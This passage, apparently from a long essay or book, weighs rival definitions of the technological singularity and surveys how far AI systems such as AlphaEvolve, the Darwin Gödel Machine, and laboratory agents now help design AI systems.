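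- **Only the program designs.** It worked towards a stated goal, and nature has none. But the goal came from people. Machines that stopped following a stated goal and merely competed to be copied would no longer count as designing, although they would be more independent of people than before.
- **Both design, but only the program belongs to technology.** This is the definition by ancestry, and it makes the classification of life depend on how life began.

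The last answer seems the safest. It could go wrong only if somebody discovered that life on Earth had a maker, while the second and third could misclassify machines that an ordinary laboratory might build.

Natural selection is more plausibly capable of open-ended improvement than programs like Tierra, a 1990s simulation in which small pieces of code compete for computer time and memory. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that evolution in such simple artificial worlds tends to peter out. In nature, other evolving organisms make up much of each creature's environment, so the problem to be solved keeps changing.

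### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In his model, each growth mode is a way of life that grows exponentially at its own rate, and a faster mode begins very small inside a slower one. This series of modes does not depend on who designs what, and some of the transitions happened in prehistory.

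A sum of exponentials can therefore grow slowly for a long time and then quickly. Suppose an old economy is a thousand times as large as a new one, and the old economy doubles every 900 years while the new one doubles every 15. After a century, the new economy is still less than a tenth the size of the old one, but it overtakes the old one about fifty years later.

A plain sum makes the Industrial Revolution too abrupt, so Hanson preferred to combine two modes x and y by the formula

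(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum, and a larger a makes the transition sharper. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, because hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour. It had a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, because farming and industry helped each other. The table gives the results, with the growth of the largest animal brains added for comparison. The last column shows the previous doubling time divided by the current one.

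| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 | 144 times |

The industrial figures look strange because, in this fit, the world was still in the middle of a slow transition when Hanson wrote. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years.

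A decade later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson called these transitions singularities. He counted the agricultural and industrial revolutions and, much more speculatively, two earlier ones, the start of animal brain growth and the start of the hunting economy. The next would be the third or the fifth. If it followed the pattern, he wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. (His speed-ups of 60 to 250 times would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months.) He expected the cause to be machines that could replace human labour, which would not need to be more intelligent than people.

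The industrial economy had already doubled more times than the hunting or farming economy did, so the next transition seemed overdue. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had, he expected the transition by around 2075. But six more doublings of 15 years each would end nearer 2100.

The evidence for such a pattern is thin. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004, but it had eight adjustable numbers, and extra adjustable numbers nearly always improve a fit. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson himself calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". The quantity that grows also changes between eras, from brain size to population to economic output, and a doubling of one need not be comparable with a doubling of another. The Hanson (2000) version of the paper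 says the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode within a century.

Yudkowsky objected that the forecast ignores what causes the transition. An AI that rewrites itself would change the economy very differently from a series of drugs that each add five points to people's IQ, so it would be a strange coincidence if both led to a doubling time of one month. He guessed something like seven years for the drugs.

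In Hanson's scheme, biological evolution counts where it shows up as a change in a growth rate. Biologists would rank the origin of life, the genetic code and sex among the most important events in the history of life, but the table omits them because there is no record of a growing quantity that would reveal them.

### Turchin's new levels of control

Valentin Turchin's account includes events in biological evolution. He defines a metasystem transition as the integration of several systems under a new level of control. He calls it the "quantum of evolution", and his examples are self-copying molecules, multicellular organisms, intelligent organisms and human society. A multicellular body, for instance, controls when its cells divide, although the ancestors of those cells lived independently.

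Turchin and Joslyn (1993) arrange part of this history as a ladder, in which each step controls the one before:

- Control of position is movement.
- Control of movement is the simple reflex.
- Control of simple reflexes is the complex reflex.
- Control of reflexes is learning by association.
- Control of association is human thinking.
- Control of human thinking is culture.

On this ladder, something later came to control the levels that Yudkowsky calls protected. Culture already controls thinking, in Turchin's sense, whenever a school teaches children to check a proof. Yudkowsky would answer that culture barely alters the brain. They agree about the facts here but disagree about how deep the control has to go.

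The definition does not depend on what a system is made of or require that it be designed. A network of people and programs that coordinated its members could qualify as easily as a body. But Turchin allows for transitions "of various scales", so there may be thousands of small ones, and the theory does not identify any of them as *the* singularity. Sandberg adds that the model is largely qualitative, so nobody can calculate when the next transition will come without a detailed account of the parts and how they interact. He also considers it an open question whether similar circumstances would lead to similar new forms of organisation.

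### Chaisson's denial that the next step is special

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson goes further and places the technological singularity in a series that began with the Big Bang. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone and calls the coming one no more or less significant than many before it. He accepts that machines may overtake or merge with people, and considers this quite ordinary. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, summarises the position this way: Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity.

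Chaisson uses a single measure of complexity for all systems, the energy that flows through them each second per unit of mass. In watts per kilogram, his figures are about 0.00001 for the Milky Way, about 1 for the most efficient plants, up to 10 for animals, about 300 for modern society and about 3,000 for jet aircraft. The values rise from physical to biological to cultural systems, and he sees no point at which a new kind of process begins.

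Power per kilogram is easy to apply, but it is a doubtful measure of complexity. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, or about 14 watts per kilogram. A one-kilogram, 2,000-watt electric kettle uses more than a hundred times as much power per kilogram.

Chaisson's conclusion could be right even without the measure, but it answers a different question from the one most people are asking. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs was decisive for them, even though it was trivial in the history of the galaxy. Chaisson allows in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) that the singularity may be central to beings on Earth. A definition based on human history can still pick out one event, even if everything he says about cosmic history is true.

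### The date each position gives

The positions differ by billions of years, even where their holders agree about what happened.

| Position | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| Selection designs, and life counts as technology | About four billion years ago |
| A line must be able to change its own method to some extent | More than a billion years ago, with sexual reproduction at the latest |
| A line must be able to rewrite its whole method (Yudkowsky) | Still to come when he wrote in 2008 |
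| Only lines that began with an intelligent maker count | When such a line designs its own successors, unless life itself had a maker |
| Technology continues evolution, and the singularity is its merger with human intelligence (Kurzweil) | 2045 |
| Machines are the successors of people in one lineage (Butler) | None given; machine supremacy is "simply a question of time" |
| Any jump to a much faster growth mode counts (Hanson) | About 10,000 years ago and again in the past few centuries, perhaps twice before that; the next by about 2075 |
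| Any new level of control counts (Turchin) | Many dates, from the first self-copying molecules onwards |
| Any major milestone counts, and none is special (Chaisson) | Many dates since the Big Bang; the current one perhaps began with agriculture |

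## Mechanical, biological and cybernetic technology

Defining technology by ancestry separates wild bacteria from automatic factories, but some things have both biological and engineered origins. Biologists have put a synthetic genome into a living cell, researchers have used a program to choose the shape of a living robot, and people with implants are part organism and part machine. If one of these lineages began to design its own successors, people who accepted the successor criterion could still disagree about whether it counted as technology.

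### Three classes with blurred edges

Mechanical technology consists of manufactured, non-living parts and the software that runs on them. Biological technology consists of cells, organisms or viruses that people or their machines have built or altered. Cybernetic technology joins living and machine parts through feedback, so that each responds to the other. Examples range in size from a patient with a pacemaker that senses the heartbeat to a company of people and software.

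An older sense of "cybernetic" comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who took the word from the Greek for steersman and used it in 1948 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, and the body regulates its own temperature in a similar way by sweating and shivering. Wiener's subject covers both because the same mathematics of feedback describes them, even though neither mixes living and machine parts.

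The other sense comes from "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in a 1960 article about space travel. They proposed adapting astronauts' bodies to space instead of surrounding them with an Earth-like environment. Devices would regulate the body without the astronaut having to think about it. Their example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly released chemicals.

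Neither Wiener's sense of "cybernetic" nor Clynes and Kline's "cyborg" quite fits the debate about the singularity. In Wiener's sense, nearly everything that regulates itself is cybernetic, including thermostats and bacteria, so the cybernetic class would absorb the mechanical and biological ones. Clynes and Kline's term excludes a research group because its members use their software deliberately. A class that covers both implants and research groups has to combine Wiener's feedback with Clynes and Kline's mixture of biological and mechanical parts.

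The boundaries of the other classes are also unclear. Xenobots are small swimming clusters of frog cells, and their makers disagree about what the word means. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, four of them give different accounts. Douglas Blackiston avoids the term because it is not technical. Sam Kriegman uses it for any "reconfigurable organism". Joshua Bongard uses it for a set of trajectories through the forms that frog cells can settle into, and Michael Levin uses it for a proto-organism that such cells form by default. A 2023 paper, *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here*, points out that the same unaltered frog genome can produce either a tadpole or a xenobot, so nothing in the genes distinguishes the robot from the animal.

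Three questions help to sort the cases:

- Is the designer technology?
- Is the product technology?
- Is the product a successor to its designer, which means that it can take over the designing?

A case meets the successor criterion only if all three answers are yes.

### Printers and crawling robots

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print as many of its own parts as possible. In 2008 the first model, Darwin, printed a set of its plastic parts, and people assembled them into a second working printer. Excluding nuts and bolts, a RepRap printed about half of its own components, and its owners had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods. Bowyer compared the printer's relationship with people to that of flowers with insects, since the printer makes useful goods for people and they help it reproduce.

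RepRap falls well short of Grout's printer, which copies itself without help and then makes improvements. The project published its plans, and owners made later printers better by changing the plans and sharing the results. A RepRap printer produces many of its successor's parts but designs none of them.

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had already automated the other half of the work in 2000. Their program evolved robots in a simulator from bars, motors and artificial neurons. It worked much like the program behind NASA's antenna, but scored each design by how far the robot moved in a fixed time. A 3D printer then made the bodies of a few of the highest-scoring designs. People fitted the motors, and the robots crawled across a table.

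A program designed these robots, although people chose the building blocks and how to score the designs. The robots are also clearly technology. They fall short only as successors, because they can crawl but cannot design other robots.

Combining the two projects would not automatically solve this. Suppose each printer used an evolutionary program to design better successors, and each successor received the same program. The printers might improve for many generations, but the program would be no better at designing them in the last generation than in the first. This matches Yudkowsky's description of natural selection, in which the products improve while the method stays the same.

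### Cells, xenobots and viruses

In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported the first bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome. The team put the genome, which was about 1.08 million letters long, into a cell of a related species, and the cell then grew and divided. Venter described the result as the first self-replicating species whose parent was a computer.

That description overstates the computer's role. The team had copied nearly all of the sequence from a natural bacterium, with a few changes and some coded "watermarks" that included the researchers' names. The computer stored and transmitted a sequence that had mostly evolved by natural selection. In von Neumann's terms, the team replaced the tape in an automaton whose constructor already worked.

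Writing a new genome proved much harder. The institute later tried to design a bacterium with as few genes as possible, but its first attempts, based on what biologists already knew, failed. The version that worked, published in 2016, had 473 genes, and the team did not know what 149 of them did. The team had designed this cell only in a loose sense, because it had used trial and error to find which genes it could remove.

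A program can more reasonably be called the designer of some xenobots. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) started with cells from frog embryos, which naturally form spheres covered in tiny beating hairs. When the researchers put twelve spheres in a dish of loose frog cells, the moving spheres pushed some of the cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could grow into a new swimming sphere within five days. No new spheres formed in dishes of loose cells alone, so the original spheres' movement was necessary.

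In four of five trials the spheres produced one new generation before the process stopped, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring were smaller each time, until they were too small to swim.

The researchers then used an evolutionary program to search in simulation for a shape that would produce more generations. The best one that people could build from cells was a C, like Pac-Man. In three trials, one of which a fungus cut short, C-shaped parents reached three generations on average and four at most, compared with an average of 1.2 for the spheres. According to the University of Vermont's *Team builds first living robots*, Kriegman said no human engineer would have come up with the design.

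Yet the C-shaped xenobots had spherical offspring, because nothing in their cells described the C. The parents' shape helped them build larger piles, but this advantage faded as later generations shrank. In von Neumann's automaton, by contrast, every later generation inherits a change to the tape. A line of xenobots cannot accumulate improvements in shape unless somebody sculpts each generation by hand.

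Viruses do pass on their designs, because the design is in the genome. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses* (2025) reports that the team chose 302 designs to make. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team assembled 285 of them and that 16 produced viable viruses, or about one in eighteen.

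It is uncertain how much of the design was the models' work. The researchers gave them a well-known natural virus as a template and filtered thousands of candidates before choosing which to make. In a review posted with the 2025 preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, the reviewers praised the laboratory work but noted that the sequences seemed close to known natural ones. They asked for a comparison with simpler methods, such as taking the most common letter at each position among related viruses. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a success rate of one in eighteen is impressive.

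Even if the models deserve full credit, they did not design their own successors. A virus can evolve after release, but it cannot design a genome. Being made of living material therefore makes it easier for a product to reproduce, but does not by itself enable the product to design anything.

### People who redesign themselves

Unlike printers and viruses, people can already design, so a process that improves them starts with an advantage. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) predicts that people will edit their own genomes to become more intelligent and then use that intelligence to make better edits. He calls such people "recursively self-improving organic robots". Software would simulate the effects of each change, so most people would not need to understand their own DNA in detail.

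The philosopher expects this to happen at two speeds. If parents edit their children's genomes, the gains will take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he considers too slow to be a "Biosingularity". At 25 years per generation, three centuries would allow only twelve rounds of improvement. Adults who edited their own cells would not have to wait for a new generation to grow up.

Biological enhancement may still be slow. Pearce describes how Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might then alter a second gene to reduce the pain, which could have other side effects. Pearce acknowledges that proper trials in people would take decades. If an edit takes ten years to show all its effects, greater intelligence cannot shorten the wait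 unless simulations become reliable enough to replace the trial.

An adult who edits her own genome produces no new person, so her successor is her own later self. That should not disqualify the case, since a program that rewrites its own files doesn't produce a separate program either. It is harder to decide whether she counts as technology. Before the first edit she is an ordinary human being, even if we call her an organic robot. After several edits, part of her ability to design comes from earlier design work. By this reasoning, technology first designs its own successor when an already enhanced person designs the next enhancement, even if the first edit was more difficult.

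Implants raise the same problem. Suppose a company gives its engineers a brain implant that improves their memory. They design a better implant, receive it themselves, and design an even better one. Existing implants restore abilities, for example by letting deaf people hear or paralysed people move a cursor. Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person a better engineer.

The implant in this example can't design anything by itself, so a new implant is not a successor to the old one in the required sense. The designer is the engineer with her implant, and the successor is the same engineer with the next model. Whether this designer counts as technology might depend on how much of the work the implant does. Switching off the implant to see how much the engineer slows down won't measure that share if neither can design without the other. Removing either would then stop all the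 work, so the test would attribute 100 per cent of it to each.

Any threshold would also be arbitrary. She would still be a person with a tool if the implant did 1 per cent of the thinking, but would seem more like a machine with some living parts if it did 99 per cent. If the company upgraded the implant in small steps, no single upgrade would change her from a person into a machine.

### A research group as one unit

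A research group of people and AI systems could be a single designer even without implants or edited genes. Vinge's idea that networks and their users could together become superintelligent depends on this possibility, and biologists have recently asked what it would take for people and AI to form one unit.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing interdependence could make humans and AI an integrated individual on which selection acts as a whole. The complex cells of animals and plants are a precedent, because they began as a merger between two kinds of microbe.

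For selection to act on a group as a whole, groups must vary, reproduce and resemble their parent groups. Outside rules can impose these properties on partners that lack them. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) illustrates this with an experiment on 60 small communities, each a mixture of red and green bacteria of the same strain. Every two days, the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture, which looked yellow, and used each to start two new ones. When they chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds. Selecting for yellow preserved both colours, although bacteria benefited from being in a yellow community only because of the experimenters' rule.

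Rainey thinks a social rule could do the same for people and AI. If every child received a copy of the AI system its parents had used, families would differ in their combinations of people and AI, and children would inherit those combinations. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable". That seems too confident, since selection on human families takes many generations and AI systems change within months. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) describes his latest paper more cautiously, as a way to recognise a human–AI individual rather than a prediction that one will arise.

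That paper, Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), gives an example closer to a research group. Companies vary and compete, but they do not normally reproduce in the biological sense. If an AI system stored a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit people and create a similar company. Competition could then favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most descendants.

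This kind of reproduction is different from design. A company that made a thousand exact copies of itself could be an evolutionary individual without designing anything. A research group that redesigned its AI systems every year would come closer to meeting the successor criterion, even if it never produced a second group. Rainey's conditions therefore cannot serve as a test for the singularity, although they help show when a group has become more than people using the same tools.

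Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds a separate test of whether people and AI think as one. His scale has five levels:

1. People use AI for particular tasks and could stop without changing how they think.
2. AI organises information for them, but they keep the goals and do the judging.
3. Each side's next step regularly depends on what the other has just done.
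4. People and AI share records, so that their joint history shapes what both do later.
5. People and AI jointly maintain and revise the same representations of events, which guide many kinds of thinking.

Shi considers the second level common and the third emerging, and thinks the fourth may be possible in some workflows. Nobody has established the fifth. By his standard, a research group today is a closely coupled system, not one mind.

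But a group can design something together without being one mind, as the company behind the Boeing 747 did. If a research group builds an AI system that takes over some of its design work, the resulting group can design the next group, so it is a successor. However, it contains people, and groups of people with tools have been improving themselves for centuries. It therefore meets the criterion as a case of technology only if the AI systems do a large enough share of the designing. That share is as hard to measure as it is for the engineer and her implant, because the people and the AI systems need each other.

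### The verdicts

The table answers the three questions by ordinary usage.

| Case | Is the designer technology? | Is the product technology? | Is the product a successor to its designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepRap printers | No, people design them | Yes | No |
| Lipson and Pollack's robots | Yes, within limits that people set | Yes | No, they can only crawl |
| Cell with a synthetic genome | No, people edited a natural genome | Disputed | No |
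| C-shaped xenobots | Yes, as regards the shape | Disputed | No, and their offspring lose the shape |
| Viruses with AI-written genomes | Yes, but from a natural template | Disputed | No |
| People who edit their own genomes | Not at first, then partly | Disputed | Yes |
| Engineers with implants | Partly | Partly | Yes, if engineer and implant count as one |
| Research group of people and AI | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the new group can design the next |

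None of the eight cases gets a clear yes on all three questions. The products designed by programs could not design anything themselves, and people helped design every product that could. A program that designed a better designer of programs would avoid both problems, and it would have no living parts whose status could be disputed.

The disputed entries come from the word "technology", and several changes to its definition might remove them.

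### Technology as what people make

The simplest change is to distinguish technology, which is made, from organisms, which are born. This counts the printers, the crawling robots, the implants and any AI system as technology. The synthetic-genome cell is harder to classify, because people made the first one but its descendants were born through cell division. The C-shaped xenobots are equally hard to classify, because their offspring were neither born in the usual way nor built by people.

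A definition by ancestry counts the cell's descendants as technology too, but it is too broad. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. If altering an embryo is enough to make it technology, the twins are technology, and so are all their future descendants. A family tree has 1,024 places for ancestors ten generations back, and an edited ancestor in any one of them would make a person technology. The definition has a similar problem with maize, which farmers bred from a wild grass over thousands of years.

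A better version of the criterion would measure how much of a thing's ability to design comes from earlier design. The twins would not count, because almost none of their future ability would come from design, while an AI system would count because nearly all of its ability does. Those results are sensible, but intermediate cases get only a degree instead of a yes or no, and nobody can calculate that degree for an engineer and an implant that depend on each other.

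### Technology as what does a job

The economist Brian Arthur defined technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. This definition ignores what a thing is made of and where it came from, so it could admit every product in the table. Xenobots would qualify once they served a human purpose. Kriegman and colleagues simulated a swarm of them that closed electrical circuits by accidentally pushing loose wires together, and the number of lights it switched on grew with the square of time.

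Under this definition, however, wild yeast would become technology when a baker put it in dough, and an engineer would become technology when a company hired her. Like the strict definition by a maker's purpose, this definition would also exclude automatic factories that no longer served people.

Biologists use "function" in another sense, in which a wing is for flying whether or not anybody uses the bird. In that sense, such factories could count, because their parts would have functions within the factories. But every organism would count too, which would move the singularity back to the origin of life.

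Function is more useful than material for defining a successor, because the new designer must be able to do the old one's job. An AI system can therefore succeed a human engineer even though the two are made of different materials.

### Technology as what serves other people's goals

Under another proposal, a thing is technology if it works towards goals that somebody else has chosen. The printers, the evolutionary programs and the genome models all qualify. People who edit their own genomes do not, because they choose their own aims. An employee with an implant might qualify while working towards an employer's goals.

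The proposal conflicts with the stronger sense of "its own successors", which requires the line to choose its own goals. Under the proposal, a line that did so would no longer be technology, so the singularity would be impossible by definition. Using only the weaker sense, in which people set the goals, avoids this contradiction but excludes the machines that have become most independent of people.

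In mixed systems, control over goals can shift without anyone deciding to shift it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares people in a human–AI individual with mitochondria, the parts of complex cells that supply energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, but they now have little of their original genome and depend on the cell's nucleus. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the partner that began the association will control it. Members of a group might think they were choosing its goals when they had been following their AI system's recommendations for years. An outside observer would find it hard to say when control had shifted, so this definition is poorly suited to dating an event, even though control matters a great deal to the people involved.

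### Leaving the material out

A substrate-neutral definition would drop the word "technology" and define the singularity as the point at which a designer, whatever it is made of, produces a better designer, which then does the same. This definition includes self-edited people, engineers with implants, research groups and AI systems. It excludes the printers, the crawling robots, the cell, the xenobots and the viruses because none of them can design. An engineer and an implant count as one designer, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the implant does half the work.

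Removing the word brings back two old problems. The definition no longer excludes living things as such, so if natural selection counts as designing, another criterion is needed to exclude it, such as Yudkowsky's requirement that a process be able to rewrite its own method. The definition also seems to include education, because teachers produce students who become better teachers and researchers, and universities have done this for centuries.

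One could exclude schools by requiring that each step change the designer's basic equipment as well as its knowledge. Editing a brain's genes would then count, but teaching it algebra would not. The distinction is less clear for neural networks, because training changes the strengths of their connections, much as learning does in a brain. But developers can also change a network's structure and learning procedure, which a school cannot do to its students. With this condition added, a substrate-neutral definition classifies these cases better than the alternatives do.

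It also combines events that some people would separate. After nearly a decade of work on the debate, Eden concludes that "singularity" refers to two very different scenarios. In one, AI systems surpass people and, without precautions, may threaten human survival. In the other, people merge with technology, and their superintelligent descendants overcome disease and ageing. He blames the shared name for endless confusion, including in the press.

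Pearce calls the contrast between biological and artificial successors convenient but possibly a false dichotomy. He expects enhanced bodies to contain more and more synthetic parts, and enhanced people to rely on AI for their next improvements. The example of the engineers with implants supports his view, because a long series of small upgrades could lead from one of Eden's scenarios to something close to the other.

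Two outcomes can be distinct even if a gradual path connects them. But Eden's description also associates AI with danger and human enhancement with benefit, when AI systems might serve people well and enhanced people might oppress everyone else. Pearce thinks the greatest threat to the future is unchanged human nature, with its inherited tendency to violence, rather than runaway software.

Whether the new designers were enhanced humans or machines would matter to anyone alive at the time, however well or badly either scenario turned out. People could hope to become enhanced designers themselves, or to have children who did, whereas if the designers were machines, people would depend on how those machines treated them.

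## How far AI systems now design AI systems

Companies that build AI models are research groups of people and AI systems, so they come closer to meeting the successor criterion as their AI systems do more of the designing. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much their AI systems do, but these are hard to compare because one measures code, another running time, and a third the work that an AI system leads. Two systems that improve AI software in a loop, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, are easier to assess because their makers described every step.

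### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that improves other programs. It resembles the evolutionary program behind NASA's antenna, but language models propose the variations, which are no longer random. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores any version automatically.
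2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models read the prompt and propose edits to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad versions cheaply.
5. It stores the result in the database and starts again.

Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which the hardware splits into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block size, which sped up this operation by 23 per cent on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Another rule it found, for assigning jobs to machines, recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, which would otherwise go to waste.

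Since Gemini models propose the edits, Gemini has helped to train its own successors. Stronger language models, in turn, make AlphaEvolve work better. But the gains so far are small. If each new Gemini cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 generations. Judging by the two figures, the operation that AlphaEvolve sped up takes only about 5 per cent of training time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than that. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that the feedback takes months to reach the next version.

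AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. Human designers checked the change, and other design software later found the same reduction independently. By May 2026 engineers were using AlphaEvolve regularly on the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described one new circuit as an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The engineers still write the scoring function, so they decide what counts as a better design.

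### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent.

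After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

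The improvements carried over to a newer language model that the researchers had not used in the search. With that model, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent.

A comparison run is more informative about the successor criterion than the scores are. In that run, the original agent made all the modifications, so later agents could become better programmers but never designed agents themselves. Progress soon levelled off, whereas the full system kept improving. This suggests that the full system's agents had become better at designing agents, which none of the printers or crawling robots could do.

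The language model never changed, because training a new one would have cost too much. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed as people had set them. The agents were therefore much like Yudkowsky's scientists, who improve their tools and methods but keep the same brains.

Later systems can modify more of the method. Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all the agents descended from it, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works.

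*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement. Each system must help build a next system for which an equally large improvement takes less work, or the same resources yield a larger one, and these gains must continue in later systems. The comparison run meets part of this standard, since the self-modified agents got further than the fixed one in the same number of rounds. It doesn't show that improvements took less work as the run went on, and a score capped at 100 per cent would be a poor measure of that.

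### What the laboratories measure

In June 2026 Anthropic said that, by its own count, its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do.

Faster coding also stops speeding up research once something else becomes the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic.

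Anthropic's second measure comes closer to measuring design. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is a strong word for work that people still supervise. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and they may overrate the work of a related model. A constant bias could not explain most of the rise, but an outside rater would make both figures more convincing.

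OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By the company's measurements, its agents had reached that level. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

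| Measure | Figure | What it counts | Who did the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code | Over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Code that Claude wrote, as a share of the code the company accepted | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: work that Claude "leads" | 26 per cent in August 2026 | A share of AI research and development, under human supervision | Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays | 3.1 for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | Agents' running time, in units of eight hours | OpenAI, from its usage records |
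| OpenAI: tasks that needed people | Over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours, in the six months before September 2026 | Tasks in which a person intervened at least once | OpenAI, with an AI system judging success |

An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the 3.1 workdays as one that succeeds, so the figure does not mean that agents do three-quarters of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that the figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

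All these measures concern AI's participation, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. The pace of progress is a more direct test. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Even a lasting doubling of the pace would double the growth rate k in the exponential equation only once, without adding the extra feedback that leads to a finite-time singularity.

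### Research without an automatic score

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both rely on an automatic score. Much research has no such score, because somebody has to choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such work. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

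They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. People intervened only to fix one bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

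The agents failed mainly in judgement. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their language-model budgets unspent. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, although they needed to start again.

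Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one project, but both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents that lack this judgement could still design a great deal.

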